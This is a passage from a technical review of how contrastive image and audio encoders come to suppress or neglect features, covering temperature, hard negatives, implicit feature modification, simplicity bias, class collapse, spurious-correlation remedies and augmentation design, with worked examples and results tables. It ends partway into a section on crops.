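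Robinson and colleagues trained 33 encoders on Trifeature with SimCLR, without the usual recolouring, so both views kept their colour. They trained another seven on photographs overlaid with digits, similar to those of Chen, Luo and Li. Within each set, the encoders differed in temperature or in how strongly training favoured hard negatives. Encoders with a lower loss tended to make fewer errors on colour and digits, but more on shape, texture and the object in the photograph.

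These correlations are weaker evidence than they first appear. Robinson and colleagues computed all the losses at a temperature of 0.5 to make them comparable. An encoder trained at a lower temperature minimised a different quantity, so a higher loss at 0.5 is not very surprising. The correlations do show that a developer who chose the encoder with the lowest loss could end up with one of the worst for shape. But they compare encoders trained with different settings, so they do not show that any one encoder gets worse at shapes as its loss falls.

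The networks also differed in their second preference. Hermann and Lampinen found that networks trained with labels preferred shape to texture when both predicted the answer, but the contrastive encoders always did better on texture than on shape. So how easily a feature can be read from an untrained network predicts which feature ranks first here, but not the whole ranking.

### Making the task harder

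If an encoder can distinguish easy negatives by colour alone, harder ones might force it to learn more. A low temperature emphasises hard negatives by concentrating the repulsion on those closest to the anchor. The negatives can also be weighted directly. *Clustering-based hard negative sampling for supervised contrastive speaker verification* (2025) multiplies each negative's exponential term by exp(βs), where s is its similarity to the anchor and β sets the strength of the weighting. Setting β = 0 gives the ordinary loss.

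The weighting divides the push among the negatives as a lower temperature would, because exp(βs) · exp(s/τ) = exp((β + 1/τ)s). In the first section's example, β = 8 would raise the closer negative's share of the push from 69% to 98%, just as lowering the temperature from 0.5 to 0.1 did.

Robinson and colleagues varied the temperature and β on Trifeature. When the task was easy (high temperature, small β), the encoders learned colour well but shape and texture poorly. Making the task harder improved shape and texture but worsened colour. On the photographs with digits, hard negatives also improved recognition of the objects but worsened recognition of the digits. When the task was too easy, the encoder recognised the objects less well after training than it had with random weights.

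Their second proposition offers an explanation. Suppose that the anchor, its positive and all the negatives in a batch show red objects. Colour cannot identify the positive, so the encoder must use another feature, such as shape. To minimise the loss on this batch, it must spread the red objects evenly over the whole sphere. If the next batch contains only blue objects, the encoder must spread those the same way. Red and blue objects then have the same distribution of representations, which is the definition of suppressing colour. In general, if the items compared always share a set of features S, every minimiser suppresses S.

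Hard negatives push training in this direction. Once an encoder relies on colour, the negatives nearest to a red anchor are other red objects, so concentrating on them approximates the all-red batch. The approximation is rough because every batch still contains some blue objects. The proposition explains why an old feature might fade, but does not determine how much of it an encoder would lose at a given temperature.

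### Does learning a new feature cost an old one?

Zhang and colleagues repeated the temperature test with SimCLR on three datasets. For one dataset, they resampled the CelebA photographs so that black hair, smiling and gender were independent. The table shows linear-probe accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset and feature | Temperature 0.1 | Temperature 0.25 | Temperature 0.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Trifeature: colour | 100 | 100 | 100 |
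| Trifeature: texture | 91 | 99 | 92 |
| Trifeature: shape | 66 | 81 | 44 |
| CelebA: black hair | 84 | 58 | 57 |
| CelebA: smiling | 75 | 63 | 63 |
| CelebA: gender | 94 | 72 | 71 |
| Digit plus photograph: digit | 98 | 99 | 99 |
| Digit plus photograph: photograph | 29 | 10 | 10 |

Lower temperatures mostly helped the encoder learn the neglected features, though shape did best at the middle setting. There is little sign of the predicted trade-off, since colour stayed perfect throughout and all three features improved together on real faces. The lowest temperature tested was 0.1, so the encoder may lose features below that. Still, the claim that harder negatives bring in new features has better support than the claim that the encoder must lose old ones.

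Lowering the temperature can reduce accuracy, depending on the contrastive loss. *Breaking the Geometric Bottleneck* (2026) varied the temperature in supervised contrastive learning and found that probe accuracy on 100 kinds of object rose steadily with it, from 24% at 0.05 to 34% at 1.0. The paper attributes this to low temperatures squeezing the classes into too few dimensions.

Tonmoy (2026), in *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume*, found a trade-off in real data with an encoder that matches sound clips to text. Adding many recordings of spoken words to the training data raised the encoder's keyword-spotting accuracy from 13% to 89% but lowered its accuracy at recognising emotion in speech from 35% to 21%. Tonmoy then trained it further on 7,442 clips in which actors speak the same twelve sentences with different emotions, so the wording could no longer separate most clips. After 150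 steps, emotion accuracy had risen to 51%, while keyword accuracy had fallen to 85%.

Training on a second set of 29,428 clips, with captions that all named an emotion or a vocal sound such as laughter, did not change emotion accuracy. Those captions also described scenes, so the encoder could match "a man yelling" to the right clip by the ducks in the background. When Tonmoy made the captions for the same clips less varied, so that they differed only in emotion, emotion accuracy rose by 8.9 points and keyword accuracy fell. This fits the first half of the theory well, but keyword accuracy fell much less than it would have if the old feature had been completely suppressed, perhaps because the additional training was short.

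A developer who knows which feature to neutralise can apply the same idea deliberately. *Improving Domain Generalization in Contrastive Learning using Adaptive Temperature Control* (2026) uses a smaller temperature for negatives that probably come from the same source as the anchor. This increases the penalty for confusing the anchor with negatives that the encoder cannot separate from it by source alone.

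### Implicit feature modification

Robinson and colleagues wanted to make the task harder without giving up the features already learned. Their method, implicit feature modification, trains on the ordinary InfoNCE loss together with a second InfoNCE loss, computed after adversarially shifting the representations to make the anchor's positive as hard as possible to pick out.

Let v be the anchor's representation, v⁺ the positive's and vᵢ⁻ the negatives'. The adversary may move v⁺ and each vᵢ⁻ by a distance of at most ε, the budget. Finding its best move takes three steps:

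1. The loss depends on v⁺ only through the similarity vᵀv⁺, and it rises as this similarity falls. It depends on each negative only through vᵀvᵢ⁻, and rises with it.
2. Since v has length 1, a shift of length ε can change a similarity by at most ε. It achieves this maximum when it runs directly along v.
3. The best moves are therefore v⁺ → v⁺ − εv and vᵢ⁻ → vᵢ⁻ + εv. They lower the positive's similarity by ε and raise each negative's by ε.

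Dividing by the temperature gives the logits, the numbers inside the exponentials. The positive's logit falls by ε/τ and each negative's rises by ε/τ:

ℓ_ε = −log [ exp((s⁺ − ε)/τ) / ( exp((s⁺ − ε)/τ) + Σᵢ exp((sᵢ⁻ + ε)/τ) ) ]

The method minimises the average of this loss and the ordinary one. It needs no search for the worst shift and takes two lines of code.

The example from the first section has a positive at 0.9, negatives at 0.1 and 0.5, and a temperature of 0.5. With ε = 0.1, each logit moves by 0.2. The positive's exponential falls from exp(1.8) ≈ 6.05 to exp(1.6) ≈ 4.95, while the negatives' exponentials rise from 1.22 to 1.49 and from 2.72 to 3.32. The positive's share drops from 0.61 to 0.51, so the loss rises from 0.50 to 0.68. The average of the two losses is 0.59.

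In the example, the shift multiplies both negatives' exponentials by the same factor, so the closer negative receives 69% of the push among negatives both before and after the shift. Unlike a lower temperature, the method therefore does not concentrate the push on hard negatives. It increases the push by a larger percentage for anchors that the encoder already handles well. At these settings, the shifted loss pushes about 48% harder than the ordinary loss for an anchor whose positive has a 99% share, and 25% harder for the anchor in the example.

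Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(ε/τ) shows that the shifted loss is InfoNCE with 2ε subtracted from the positive's similarity. This is a margin, as used in face recognition, which requires the positive to be more similar to the anchor than the negatives are by some amount. Robinson and colleagues describe the shift as removing whichever features the encoder currently uses, and they illustrate this by finding the real images closest to a shifted representation. As a positive moves away from an anchor that shows a car, the retrieved images show cars with a different pose and colour, and eventually another type of vehicle. This is only suggestive, because moving away from the anchor was bound to retrieve images that resemble it less, and nothing in the formula singles out colour or any other feature.

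### How well it works

On Trifeature, the method improved colour, texture and shape together at all three temperatures that Robinson and colleagues tried (0.05, 0.2 and 0.5). This is its best result, because changing the temperature alone had helped some features and harmed others. On the photographs with digits, the method helped only slightly with the objects, but it did not harm the results for the digits.

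The gains on ordinary photographs were small. On a set of 100 ImageNet categories, accuracy averaged over five runs rose from 80.4% to 81.1% with the best budget, which is more than the variation between runs. On CIFAR-100, it rose from 69.0% to 70.3%. These figures don't show whether the gains came from features that the encoder had previously suppressed.

Robinson and colleagues also used chest scans of 9,180 people from a study of chronic lung disease. A linear model could explain more of the variation in two measures of breathing capacity, with the share rising from 0.566 to 0.615 for one and from 0.661 to 0.691 for the other. These gains are worthwhile, but accuracy on the graded outcomes changed little, rising at best from 50.4% to 50.6% for breathlessness and from 55.7% to 56.3% for one form of emphysema. No single budget matched or beat the baseline on every outcome, so the claim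 that the method helps with all of them depends on choosing the budget separately for each.

In *Understanding Contrastive Learning Through the Lens of Margins*, Rho, Kim and colleagues (2023) isolated the effect of subtracting a constant from the positive pair's similarity, which pushes harder on anchors that the encoder already handles well. On four photograph datasets, accuracy changed by between −0.3 and +0.7 points, which they did not consider significant. They measured only overall accuracy, so they could have missed a benefit to suppressed features.

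Zhang and colleagues later tested the method directly for suppression on the three datasets described above. The table gives accuracy in per cent for some of the eight features and the average over all of them.

| Method | Trifeature: shape | CelebA: smiling | Photograph beside a digit | Average of eight features |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SimCLR | 81 | 75 | 29 | 83 |
| Implicit feature modification | 99 | 70 | 11 | 82 |
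| Multistage training | 100 | 79 | 87 | 93 |

The method succeeded again on Trifeature, but not on photographs or faces. Accuracy on the photographs fell almost to the chance level of 10%, and results for all three face attributes got slightly worse. Zhang and colleagues object that adversarial methods do not ensure that an encoder keeps what it has already learned. Their figures support this only weakly, since accuracy on faces fell by between one and five points and accuracy on the easy Trifeature features stayed near 100%. They were also promoting a competing method, and they ran this one with its default settings. Even so, a general remedy for suppression should have done better on the photographs.

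The method has other limits. Robinson and colleagues say that it is unsuited to pixel-level shortcuts, which would include the colour fringes that Doersch and colleagues found. They also say that it does not show which features the encoder was using. *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning* (2024) reports only partial success with the method on image–text encoders.

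Multistage training, the competitor in the table, uses the second proposition more directly. Zhang and colleagues train one encoder as usual and cluster the images by their representations. They then train another encoder with negatives only from the anchor's own cluster, where the features already learned help little, and repeat the process once. The final representation joins the outputs of all three encoders, so it keeps features that a later encoder drops but an earlier one learned.

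This precaution was necessary because, in a longer run with seven stages, the encoders kept relying on the digit until the fifth stage, when one abruptly learned the photographs and got worse at the digits. To keep both, a developer has to train and run several encoders instead of one.

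## Simplicity bias and the order in which features are learned

When several encoders reach the lowest contrastive loss, the training algorithm determines which one it finds. Gradient-based training tends to find solutions that use simple features, a tendency known as simplicity bias. To study its consequences, Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, mainly define "simple" as having small weights. The simplest encoder is then the minimum-norm solution, which has the smallest sum of squared weights among all encoders with the lowest loss. For a linear encoder, they calculated exactly which features this solution keeps.

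### A linear encoder with known features

The artificial images in their model are sums of features, each with its own direction at right angles to the others. Their example is a set of cats and dogs:

- The class feature separates dogs from cats and has strength φ₁.
- The subclass feature separates fluffy animals from the rest and has strength φ₂.
- The other features, with strengths φ₃ to φ_K, are irrelevant to both. One of them might separate grass from forest in the background. Each image contains only one irrelevant feature, picked at random.

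An image is therefore

x = y·φ₁v₁ + s·φ₂v₂ + r·φₖvₖ + noise

where v₁, v₂ and vₖ are the directions of the features, and y, s and r are each +1 or −1. All combinations are equally common, so no feature is correlated with another. Augmentation replaces the noise and leaves the features alone. The encoder computes Wx + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b is a constant. It has p outputs, and p is the embedding size. The training loss is the spectral contrastive loss from the first section.

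A feature's variance measures how much the images differ along its direction. It is φ₁² for the class and φ₂² for the subclass, but φₖ²/(K − 2) for an irrelevant feature, because only one in every K − 2 images contains it. The constant b also counts as a feature, of size 1, because it takes up one of the p dimensions.

The minimum-norm solution keeps the p features with the largest variance and ignores the others. If the noise is negligible, each feature that the encoder records can lower the loss by 1, whatever its variance, so any p features give the same minimal loss. But to get this reduction, the encoder has to scale the feature to a variance of 1. This adds 1/(the feature's original variance) to the sum of squared weights, so features with low variance need larger weights.

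Take four features with strengths 0.8 (class), 1 (subclass), 1.3 and 1 (another irrelevant feature):

| Feature | Variance | Cost in squared weights |
|---|---:|---:|
| Constant | 1 | 1 |
| Subclass | 1 | 1 |
| Background | 0.845 | 1.18 |
| Class | 0.64 | 1.56 |
| Other irrelevant feature | 0.5 | 2 |

With p = 3, the encoder keeps the constant, the subclass and the background, with a total weight penalty of 3.18. It discards the class, so no classifier trained on its outputs could tell dogs from cats. An encoder that kept the class instead of the background would have the same loss but a higher weight penalty, 3.56. With p = 4, the encoder can keep the class as well.

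Xue and colleagues checked this by training linear encoders with gradient descent while varying the strength of one irrelevant feature. The encoders stopped representing the class once that feature's variance exceeded that of the class feature. When the variances were equal, an encoder could learn either feature.

The rule fits the two-digit experiment described earlier, since a larger digit changes more pixels and so has more variance. It is less helpful for a feature like shape, which does not correspond to any single direction in pixel space. A deep network can learn such a feature, but the feature's variance in the input is not a good measure of how hard it is to learn.

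### Does a larger embedding help?

If the encoder drops the class because it lacks dimensions, a larger embedding should bring the class back. Xue and colleagues tested this on images with random bits attached, the set-up Chen, Luo and Li had used to show suppression. They used two bits for CIFAR-10 and one for CIFAR-100, and varied the network's width, with 32, 512 or 1,024 filters in the last block. The table gives linear-probe accuracy in per cent.

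| Filters in the last block | CIFAR-10: ten kinds of object | CIFAR-10: vehicle or animal | CIFAR-100: 100 kinds of object | CIFAR-100: 20 broader groups |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 32 | 34.4 | 86.7 | 11.7 | 23.5 |
| 512 | 72.0 | 96.8 | 34.1 | 52.3 |
| 1,024 | 76.7 | 97.7 | 38.5 | 57.4 |

These gains overstate the effect of embedding size, because every layer of the network became wider. In a better-controlled test, Xue and colleagues made only the last block of the narrow network 16 times wider. Accuracy on the ten kinds of object still rose from 34.4% to 58.1%. A wider last block would probably help on ordinary photographs too, so some of this gain may be unrelated to the random bits.

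An encoder may also use fewer dimensions than it has outputs, so adding outputs does not help if training leaves them unused. Meta AI's *Understanding dimensional collapse* describes a SimCLR model in which about 30 dimensions of the embedding had no variation.

Xue and colleagues' second result on suppression covers a case where no increase in embedding size helps. Suppose there are so many possible irrelevant features that almost every image has one to itself, such as a distinctive background. Suppose also that augmentation leaves this feature unchanged but slightly alters the class and subclass features. The minimum-norm solution then does not encode the class.

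The background is more useful to the encoder than the class here because it identifies the image exactly and is identical in both views. The class feature differs a little between views, so using it would move the two views apart for no benefit. A larger embedding does not change this. In the experiments that attached random numbers to images of handwritten digits, a larger embedding reduced suppression when the numbers had few bits, but not when they had 15. Fifteen bits give 32,768 possible numbers, so nearly every image in a typical batch has its own. The remedy in such cases is an augmentation that disrupts the irrelevant feature.

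### Class collapse

Supervised contrastive learning pulls all images in a class together, so it gives the encoder no reason to distinguish ducks from gulls if both are labeled "waterbird". In class collapse, all members of a class get nearly the same representation, so a later classifier cannot tell the subclasses apart. *The Details Matter* (2022) already explored ways to prevent this.

Xue and colleagues show that the loss only partly explains this. Every encoder that minimises their supervised loss gives all training images of a class the same representation, but some of these encoders can still separate the subclasses almost perfectly on new images.

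This is possible because each training image has its own noise. An encoder can respond to fluffiness and use the noise in each training image to cancel that response exactly. A new image has different noise, so the response to fluffiness remains. The cancellation needs large weights, so the minimum-norm solution does not respond to fluffiness at all. Its outputs therefore predict the subclass no better than chance on both training images and new ones.

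Xue and colleagues proved that gradient descent can learn the subclasses early in training if the initial weights are small and the subclass feature has a large enough average over the whole dataset. In their simulations, the encoder first separated all four combinations of class and subclass, then merged the subclasses again.

They saw the same pattern when they trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-100 using only the labels for its 20 broader groups. A linear probe's accuracy on the 100 kinds of object rose for about 200 epochs (passes through the data) and then fell for the remaining 800. On some kinds it reached about 80% before falling. Accuracy on the 20 groups never fell, so a developer who tracked only accuracy on the groups would not have noticed the loss.

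### Combining the two losses

Labels help the encoder keep the class, while training on individual images helps it keep the subclasses. Xue and colleagues therefore analysed a weighted sum, which other researchers had already found useful in practice:

joint loss = β · supervised loss + (1 − β) · unsupervised loss

With β = 0.5, and again ignoring the noise, recording the class or the constant can lower the joint loss by 1, while any other feature can lower it by only (1 − β)² = 0.25. Minimising the loss now favours the class, even though the class needs larger weights. In the worked case with p = 3, the encoder keeps the constant and the class, and uses its last dimension for the subclass, which has more variance than the background. Xue and colleagues prove that the minimum-norm solution can keep both class and subclass when minimising either loss alone would drop one of them.

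Their experiments support this, though not equally well in every setting:

| Data and measure | Supervised loss | Unsupervised loss | Joint loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-100: subclass accuracy | 26.1% | – | 41.4% |
| Handwritten digits with random bits: class accuracy | – | 61.2% | 79.4% |
| CIFAR-100 with a random bit: subclass accuracy | 28.1% | 34.1% | 35.7% |
| CIFAR-100 with a random bit: class accuracy | 61.1% | 52.3% | 63.9% |

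The improvements are large where only one problem is present, but on CIFAR-100 with a random bit, where both can occur, the joint loss beats the better single loss by only 1.6 points on subclasses and 2.8 on classes.

The random bits were independent of the labels, which makes the joint loss more effective. If most waterbirds in the training set appear on water, the supervised part of the loss would reward the encoder for recording the water as well as the bird, because the background also differs on average between waterbird and landbird images. The joint loss is therefore better suited to cases where an unrelated feature suppresses others than to cases where a feature is spuriously correlated with the label.

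*A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) studies collapse by analysing the optimal representations rather than how representations change during training. It derives formulas for the variance within each class and uses them to recommend training settings that keep this variance above zero. The formulas match the variance measured in its experiments.

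### Does gradient descent find the smallest weights?

Xue and colleagues proved their results on suppression and collapse for the minimum-norm solution with a linear encoder. They did not prove that gradient descent reaches that solution, and they present simplicity bias as a conjecture about why subclasses disappear. Their simulations end in collapse, as the conjecture predicts. But the supervised loss is equivalent to a matrix factorisation problem, and researchers still disagree about whether gradient descent on such problems favours small weights or low rank (few independent directions).

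They also suggest how a proof might work. The gradient has two parts, one that pulls the weights towards the class averages and one that limits the weights' growth. The first part is much larger early in training and causes the encoder to learn the subclass. In a simulation, the subclass feature peaked almost exactly when the two parts became equally large, and then declined.

For unsupervised training, there is stronger support in Simon, Knutins and colleagues (2023), *On the Stepwise Nature of Self-Supervised Learning*. They analysed a linear version of Barlow Twins, a method that makes each output agree between two views and keeps different outputs uncorrelated. If the noise is negligible, their simplified loss is the same as the unsupervised loss of Xue and colleagues, apart from a constant. If training starts from small weights, the encoder learns one direction at a time. A direction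 with variance γ and starting weight s₀ stays weak until about

t = −ln(s₀²γ) / (8γ)

and then grows rapidly to full strength. Time here means the number of training steps multiplied by the learning rate.

In the worked case, where every feature starts with a weight of 0.001, the constant and the subclass emerge at a training time of about 1.7 and the background at 2.1. The class would emerge at 2.8, but by then the other three features have filled every dimension of an encoder with three outputs. An encoder with more outputs would learn the class if it trained for long enough, so a feature may be missing from a representation only because training stopped too soon.

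Simon and colleagues proved this for starting weights already aligned with the directions the encoder will learn, and also proved that the resulting solutions are exactly the minimum-norm ones. For small random starting weights, they give an informal derivation and conjecture that a full proof is possible. The remaining gap is much smaller than in the supervised case, but these results still apply only to linear models.

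They then trained a deep network, ResNet-50, with Barlow Twins, SimCLR and VICReg, another method without negatives. With all three, the number of dimensions in use grew in steps, which were clearest with small starting weights but still visible with standard settings. BYOL did not immediately show the same pattern. These experiments support the idea that encoders learn features in sequence, but they do not show which features a deep network learns at each step, such as whether it learns water before ducks.

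### What happens when features are correlated

Xue and colleagues assume that every combination of features is equally common. Correlation changes the directions of greatest variance, and the formula from Simon and colleagues shows how this affects training. If bird type and background each have a variance of 1 and agree in 95% of photographs, their correlation is 0.9. The direction in which they change together then has a variance of 1.9, and the direction in which they differ has a variance of 0.1.

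With a starting weight of 0.001, the encoder learns the shared direction at about time 0.9 and the difference at about time 20. Between those times, it can separate waterbirds on water from landbirds on land, but it gives waterbirds on land and landbirds on water the same representation. If the background is the stronger feature, the shared direction is weighted towards it, and the encoder places a waterbird on land closer to the landbirds. An encoder with a single output would never learn the difference. Hamidieh and colleagues analyse the spectral contrastive loss on four groups and similarly conclude that, as the spurious link gets stronger, the representation follows the spurious feature rather than the class.

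Real encoders also learn conflicting examples more slowly. In *Making Self-supervised Learning Robust to Spurious Correlation via Learning-speed Aware Sampling*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained SimCLR on a version of CIFAR-10 in which 95% of the images in each class had the same type of corruption and the rest had a type chosen at random. Two views of the same image became similar faster if the image had the corruption common in its class. This difference in speed roughly indicates, without class labels, which images conflict with the correlation.

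### Showing the encoder slow examples more often

Zhu and colleagues use this indication to decide how often the encoder sees each image. Their method has four steps:

1. Train normally for a few epochs, so that similarities reflect something the encoder has learned.
2. For each image i, keep a running average sᵢ of the similarity between its two views. This is its learning speed.
3. Give the image a weight of s* − γ(sᵢ − s*), or zero if that is negative. The threshold s* is a low percentile of all the learning speeds, and γ sets how strongly the method favours slow images.
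4. Draw images for training in proportion to their weights, and update the weights as training continues.

For example, if s* is 0.6 and γ is 2, an image with a learning speed of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.8, and one with a speed of 0.8 gets a weight of 0.2. The slower image therefore appears in training four times as often. Any image with a speed of 0.9 or more gets a weight of zero and does not appear again unless the weights change.

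The table shows accuracy on test images whose corruption is random, after training on data with different strengths of correlation.

| Training images with matching corruption | SimCLR | With learning-speed sampling |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 95% | 44.1% | 48.0% |
| 98% | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| 99% | 29.7% | 31.6% |
| 99.5% | 23.0% | 24.2% |

The sampling method improves accuracy at every correlation level, but it recovers little of the accuracy lost to the correlation. Raising the share of matching images from 95% to 98% lowers accuracy by more than the sampling raises it. The method helps least where the correlation is strongest, perhaps because there are so few conflicting images to sample.

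Zhu and colleagues note that their accuracy compares well with that of Just Train Twice, a supervised method that retrains a classifier with extra weight on its earlier mistakes. This comparison gives little evidence about the effect of the sampling, because plain SimCLR also did better than Just Train Twice at three of the four correlation levels. At the strongest correlation, Just Train Twice was slightly more accurate than both plain SimCLR and their method.

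The gains on real images were small. For blond men in CelebA, recall (the share of them the classifier found) rose from 37.2% to 38.9%, and precision (the share of its positive answers that were correct) rose from 63.8% to 66.7%. On chest X-rays, the classifier had to recognise scans with no sign of disease, which are less common among older patients. For these patients, recall rose from 31.6% to 34.8% and precision from 37.4% to 40.0%. Zhu and colleagues then added a second correlation, with gender, by removing 90% of the men with no sign of disease from the training set. The method still improved precision for both men and older patients.

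The sampling also raised accuracy with Barlow Twins, SimSiam and DINO, which also matches views without negatives. But accuracy differed much more between methods than it did with and without the sampling. At 95% matching corruption and without the sampling, SimSiam reached 21.2% and DINO 52.8%. Findings about spurious features in SimSiam may therefore not carry over to other methods.

An image may have a low learning speed for reasons other than a conflict with a spurious correlation. Crops of a cluttered photograph may have little in common, and an unusual animal may be hard to recognise on any background. The method shows the encoder more of these images too. That may be harmless, but it makes the method less reliable on large, messy collections than on data with one deliberately introduced correlation.

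### Evening out the spectrum

Zhu and colleagues also used singular values to measure how variation was spread across the dimensions of the representation. Singular values are large for directions in which the representation varies a lot. When the correlation in the data was stronger, they fell off faster, so more of the variation lay in a few directions. A linear classifier trained by gradient descent relies on those directions first, so if they mostly encode the corruption, the classifier learns the corruption before the object. Learning-speed sampling made the singular values fall off more slowly.

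Ghanooni, Mustafa and colleagues (2025) target this uneven spread in *Mitigating Spurious Features in Contrastive Learning with Spectral Regularization*. They identify early reliance on the strongest directions as a sign that an encoder is learning spurious features. Their earlier workshop paper, *Spectral Dynamics of Contrastive Learning with Spurious Features*, gave theoretical and experimental evidence for this.

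Their method minimises the contrastive loss while also encouraging the eigenvalues of the representation's covariance matrix to become equal. These eigenvalues are the variances along the representation's main directions. Suppose a representation had variances of 1.9 and 0.1 along the shared and difference directions from the calculation above. Making them equal would give the difference direction as much influence as the shared direction, which would move the two kinds of conflicting example further apart. Whitening also equalises the variances, but it rescales a finished representation and so can only amplify information that is already there, whereas a change during training can affect what the encoder learns.

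The method needs no labels or group information. Ghanooni and colleagues report that it consistently improves robustness and performance on new tasks with both SimCLR and SimSiam.

*Self-supervised Debiasing Using Low Rank Regularization* (2024) also finds that spurious correlations reduce the effective rank of a representation, a measure of how many directions it uses. When the researchers made the features more redundant, accuracy on conflicting examples fell quickly. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between low rank and bias, because the researchers changed the rank themselves.

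Still, equal eigenvalues do not determine which features an encoder learns. In the cats-and-dogs example, an encoder with three outputs could record the subclass, the background and the other irrelevant feature with equal variance, and so have equal eigenvalues, without recording the class. Evening out the spectrum is more likely to help when an encoder has unused dimensions and the missing feature is the next one it would have learned, but it could also fill those dimensions with noise.

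### Rare features learn slowly too

The linear calculations concern how strong a feature is when it appears, but how often it appears also matters. *Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Learning under Imbalanced Data* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies this for InfoNCE, using a simplified transformer encoder with one attention layer followed by a layer of neurons. The training data contain common and rare features, and the analysis divides training into three stages.

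At first, each neuron's weights grow along the feature directions, faster for common features than for rare ones, and stay small along noise directions. Some neurons then specialise in a single feature. By the end, each neuron has settled on a set of features, each with a strength roughly proportional to its frequency.

Imbalance in how common features are also makes neurons mix them. When all d features are equally common, the upper bound on how many a neuron combines does not grow with d. If the rarest feature is half as common as the most common one, the bound grows roughly as d to the power 0.75. Fewer neurons then specialise in a single feature, so the encoder needs more neurons to represent all the features well.

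An earlier workshop paper, *On the Training Dynamics of Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Feature Distributions*, includes a simulation with 30 neurons, five common features and four rare ones. Among the 13 neurons shown, the strongest alignment with a common feature was 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the strongest alignment with a rare feature was 0.16.

Liao and colleagues also analyse a remedy from earlier research. At each training step, it temporarily switches off the neurons with the smallest weights, which tend to be those that record rare features. This raises the loss on images with those features, so the next update strengthens the encoder's representation of them. In this model, a rare feature can eventually become about as strong as a common one. Like learning-speed sampling, the method increases the influence of images that the encoder handles badly, without requiring information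 about their content.

This theory does not directly cover spurious correlations. Liao and colleagues show that an encoder learns a rare feature less well, but they do not show the same for a rare combination of common features. A waterbird on land is a rare combination, though waterbirds and land backgrounds may each be common.

### A proof for supervised training

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, study rare combinations in a nonlinear network. However, they analyse supervised classification with the logistic loss, so their theorem does not cover InfoNCE or the spectral contrastive loss.

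In their data, the label depends on whether two inputs, each +1 or −1, differ (the XOR function). Neither input predicts the label by itself, so the network has to combine them. A third, spurious input agrees with the label in most examples and is much easier to use, because a linear rule is enough. The remaining inputs are noise.

LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that a two-layer network learning an XOR rule by stochastic gradient descent picks up the spurious input first, and that this input's influence grows exponentially. Once the network classifies most examples confidently, they contribute little to the gradient, so learning slows and the XOR rule stays weak. This happens even with about as much data as the network would need to learn XOR without the spurious input. As the number of inputs grows, accuracy approaches 100% on examples that agree with the correlation and 0% on examples that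 conflict with it.

The final result requires the share of conflicting examples to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. LaBonte and Muthukumar have only preliminary evidence for a fixed share, which is closer to a dataset like Waterbirds. That evidence suggests a milder outcome, in which the network eventually learns the XOR rule without forgetting the spurious input and represents the two in separate groups of neurons.

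## How augmentations decide what the encoder ignores

Developers choose the augmentations, though they have little control over simplicity bias. If the augmentations recolour each view at random, encoding colour would push the representations of an image's two views apart, so the encoder learns to ignore colour. The encoder can still use features that the augmentations preserve, such as the water behind a duck, to tell images apart, but it may ignore them if other features are enough.

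Choosing augmentations means guessing what later tasks will need. Random recolouring suits a task like telling ducks from cars, but it is risky for telling apart two bird species that differ mainly in plumage colour.

### Views that share only what the task needs

Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?*, turn this into a principle. They use mutual information, written I(a; b), which measures in bits how much a reveals about b. For an image x with label y, the best pair of views v₁ and v₂ minimises

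I(v₁; v₂), subject to I(v₁; y) = I(v₂; y) = I(x; y)

Each view must contain as much information about the label as the whole image does, and the two views should otherwise have as little in common as possible. If half the birds are waterbirds and every image clearly shows whether the bird is one, the label carries one bit of information, and ideal views share only that bit. Views that share less lose some of the information about the label, but the encoder can learn irrelevant features if they share more.

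The proof assumes an encoder that keeps everything the views share and nothing else. Real encoders often keep only part of what the views share, as Tian and colleagues found. They made videos of a handwritten digit moving across a photograph. One view was a series of frames, and the other was a single image that they built to share only certain features with a later frame. The table shows how well linear models could predict each feature from the encoder's output.

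| Shared by the two views | Digit error | Background error | Position error (pixels) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Digit | 16.8% | 88.6% | 13.6 |
| Background | 88.6% | 51.7% | 16.1 |
| Digit and position | 14.5% | 88.9% | 13.7 |
| Digit and background | 88.2% | 53.9% | 16.3 |
| All three | 88.8% | 56.3% | 16.2 |

Random guessing among ten classes gives a 90% error rate, so the encoder learned almost nothing about the digit when the views also shared the background. Chen, Luo and Li saw the same suppression with digits on photographs, and here changing the views was enough to reverse it.

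The principle is hard to apply without knowing the task. Tian and colleagues trained a network to transform an image's colours so that the colour channels used as the two views had less in common. Without labels, the network often removed too much, and results varied between runs. When they added 5,000 labelled images to protect the label information, accuracy on ten kinds of object rose to 86.0%, compared with 81.5% for the ordinary red, green and blue channels. But a standard colour format that separates brightness from colour gave 86.6%, and applying the learned transformation to that format raised accuracy only to 87.0%.

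### Why masking removes noise but not water

Wen and Li (2021), in *Toward Understanding the Feature Learning Process of Self-supervised Contrastive Learning*, prove that augmentations can change what a network learns during training. Their artificial images have the form

x = Mz + ξ

The columns of M are patterns that recur across images. Each image contains only a few of them, because z has few non-zero entries. The noise ξ affects every pixel and is much larger in total than the patterns. The encoder is a one-layer neural network trained by stochastic gradient descent.

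Without augmentation, the two views of an image are identical, including their noise. The noise is different in every image, so it identifies the positive very well, and the network mostly learns noise. Wen and Li add a random mask, a simplified form of cropping, which assigns each pixel at random to one of the two views and sets it to zero in the other. Noise is independent between pixels, so the views no longer share any noise. The patterns that recur across images spread over many pixels, so about half of each pattern remains in each view, and the network learns them instead. Wen and Li call this feature decoupling.

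Their experiments on CIFAR-10 photographs had similar results. With cropping alone, the network still learned features that responded to mixtures of colours. Adding colour distortion removed many of these and produced features with clearer edges and shapes.

Wen and Li use "spurious" for noise that is unique to each image, so their theorem has less bearing on spurious correlations than the word suggests. The water behind a duck is more like one of their recurring patterns, because it appears in many images and covers many pixels. Both halves of a randomly masked photograph would show the water, so masking would not decouple it.

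### Crops and object-centred photographs

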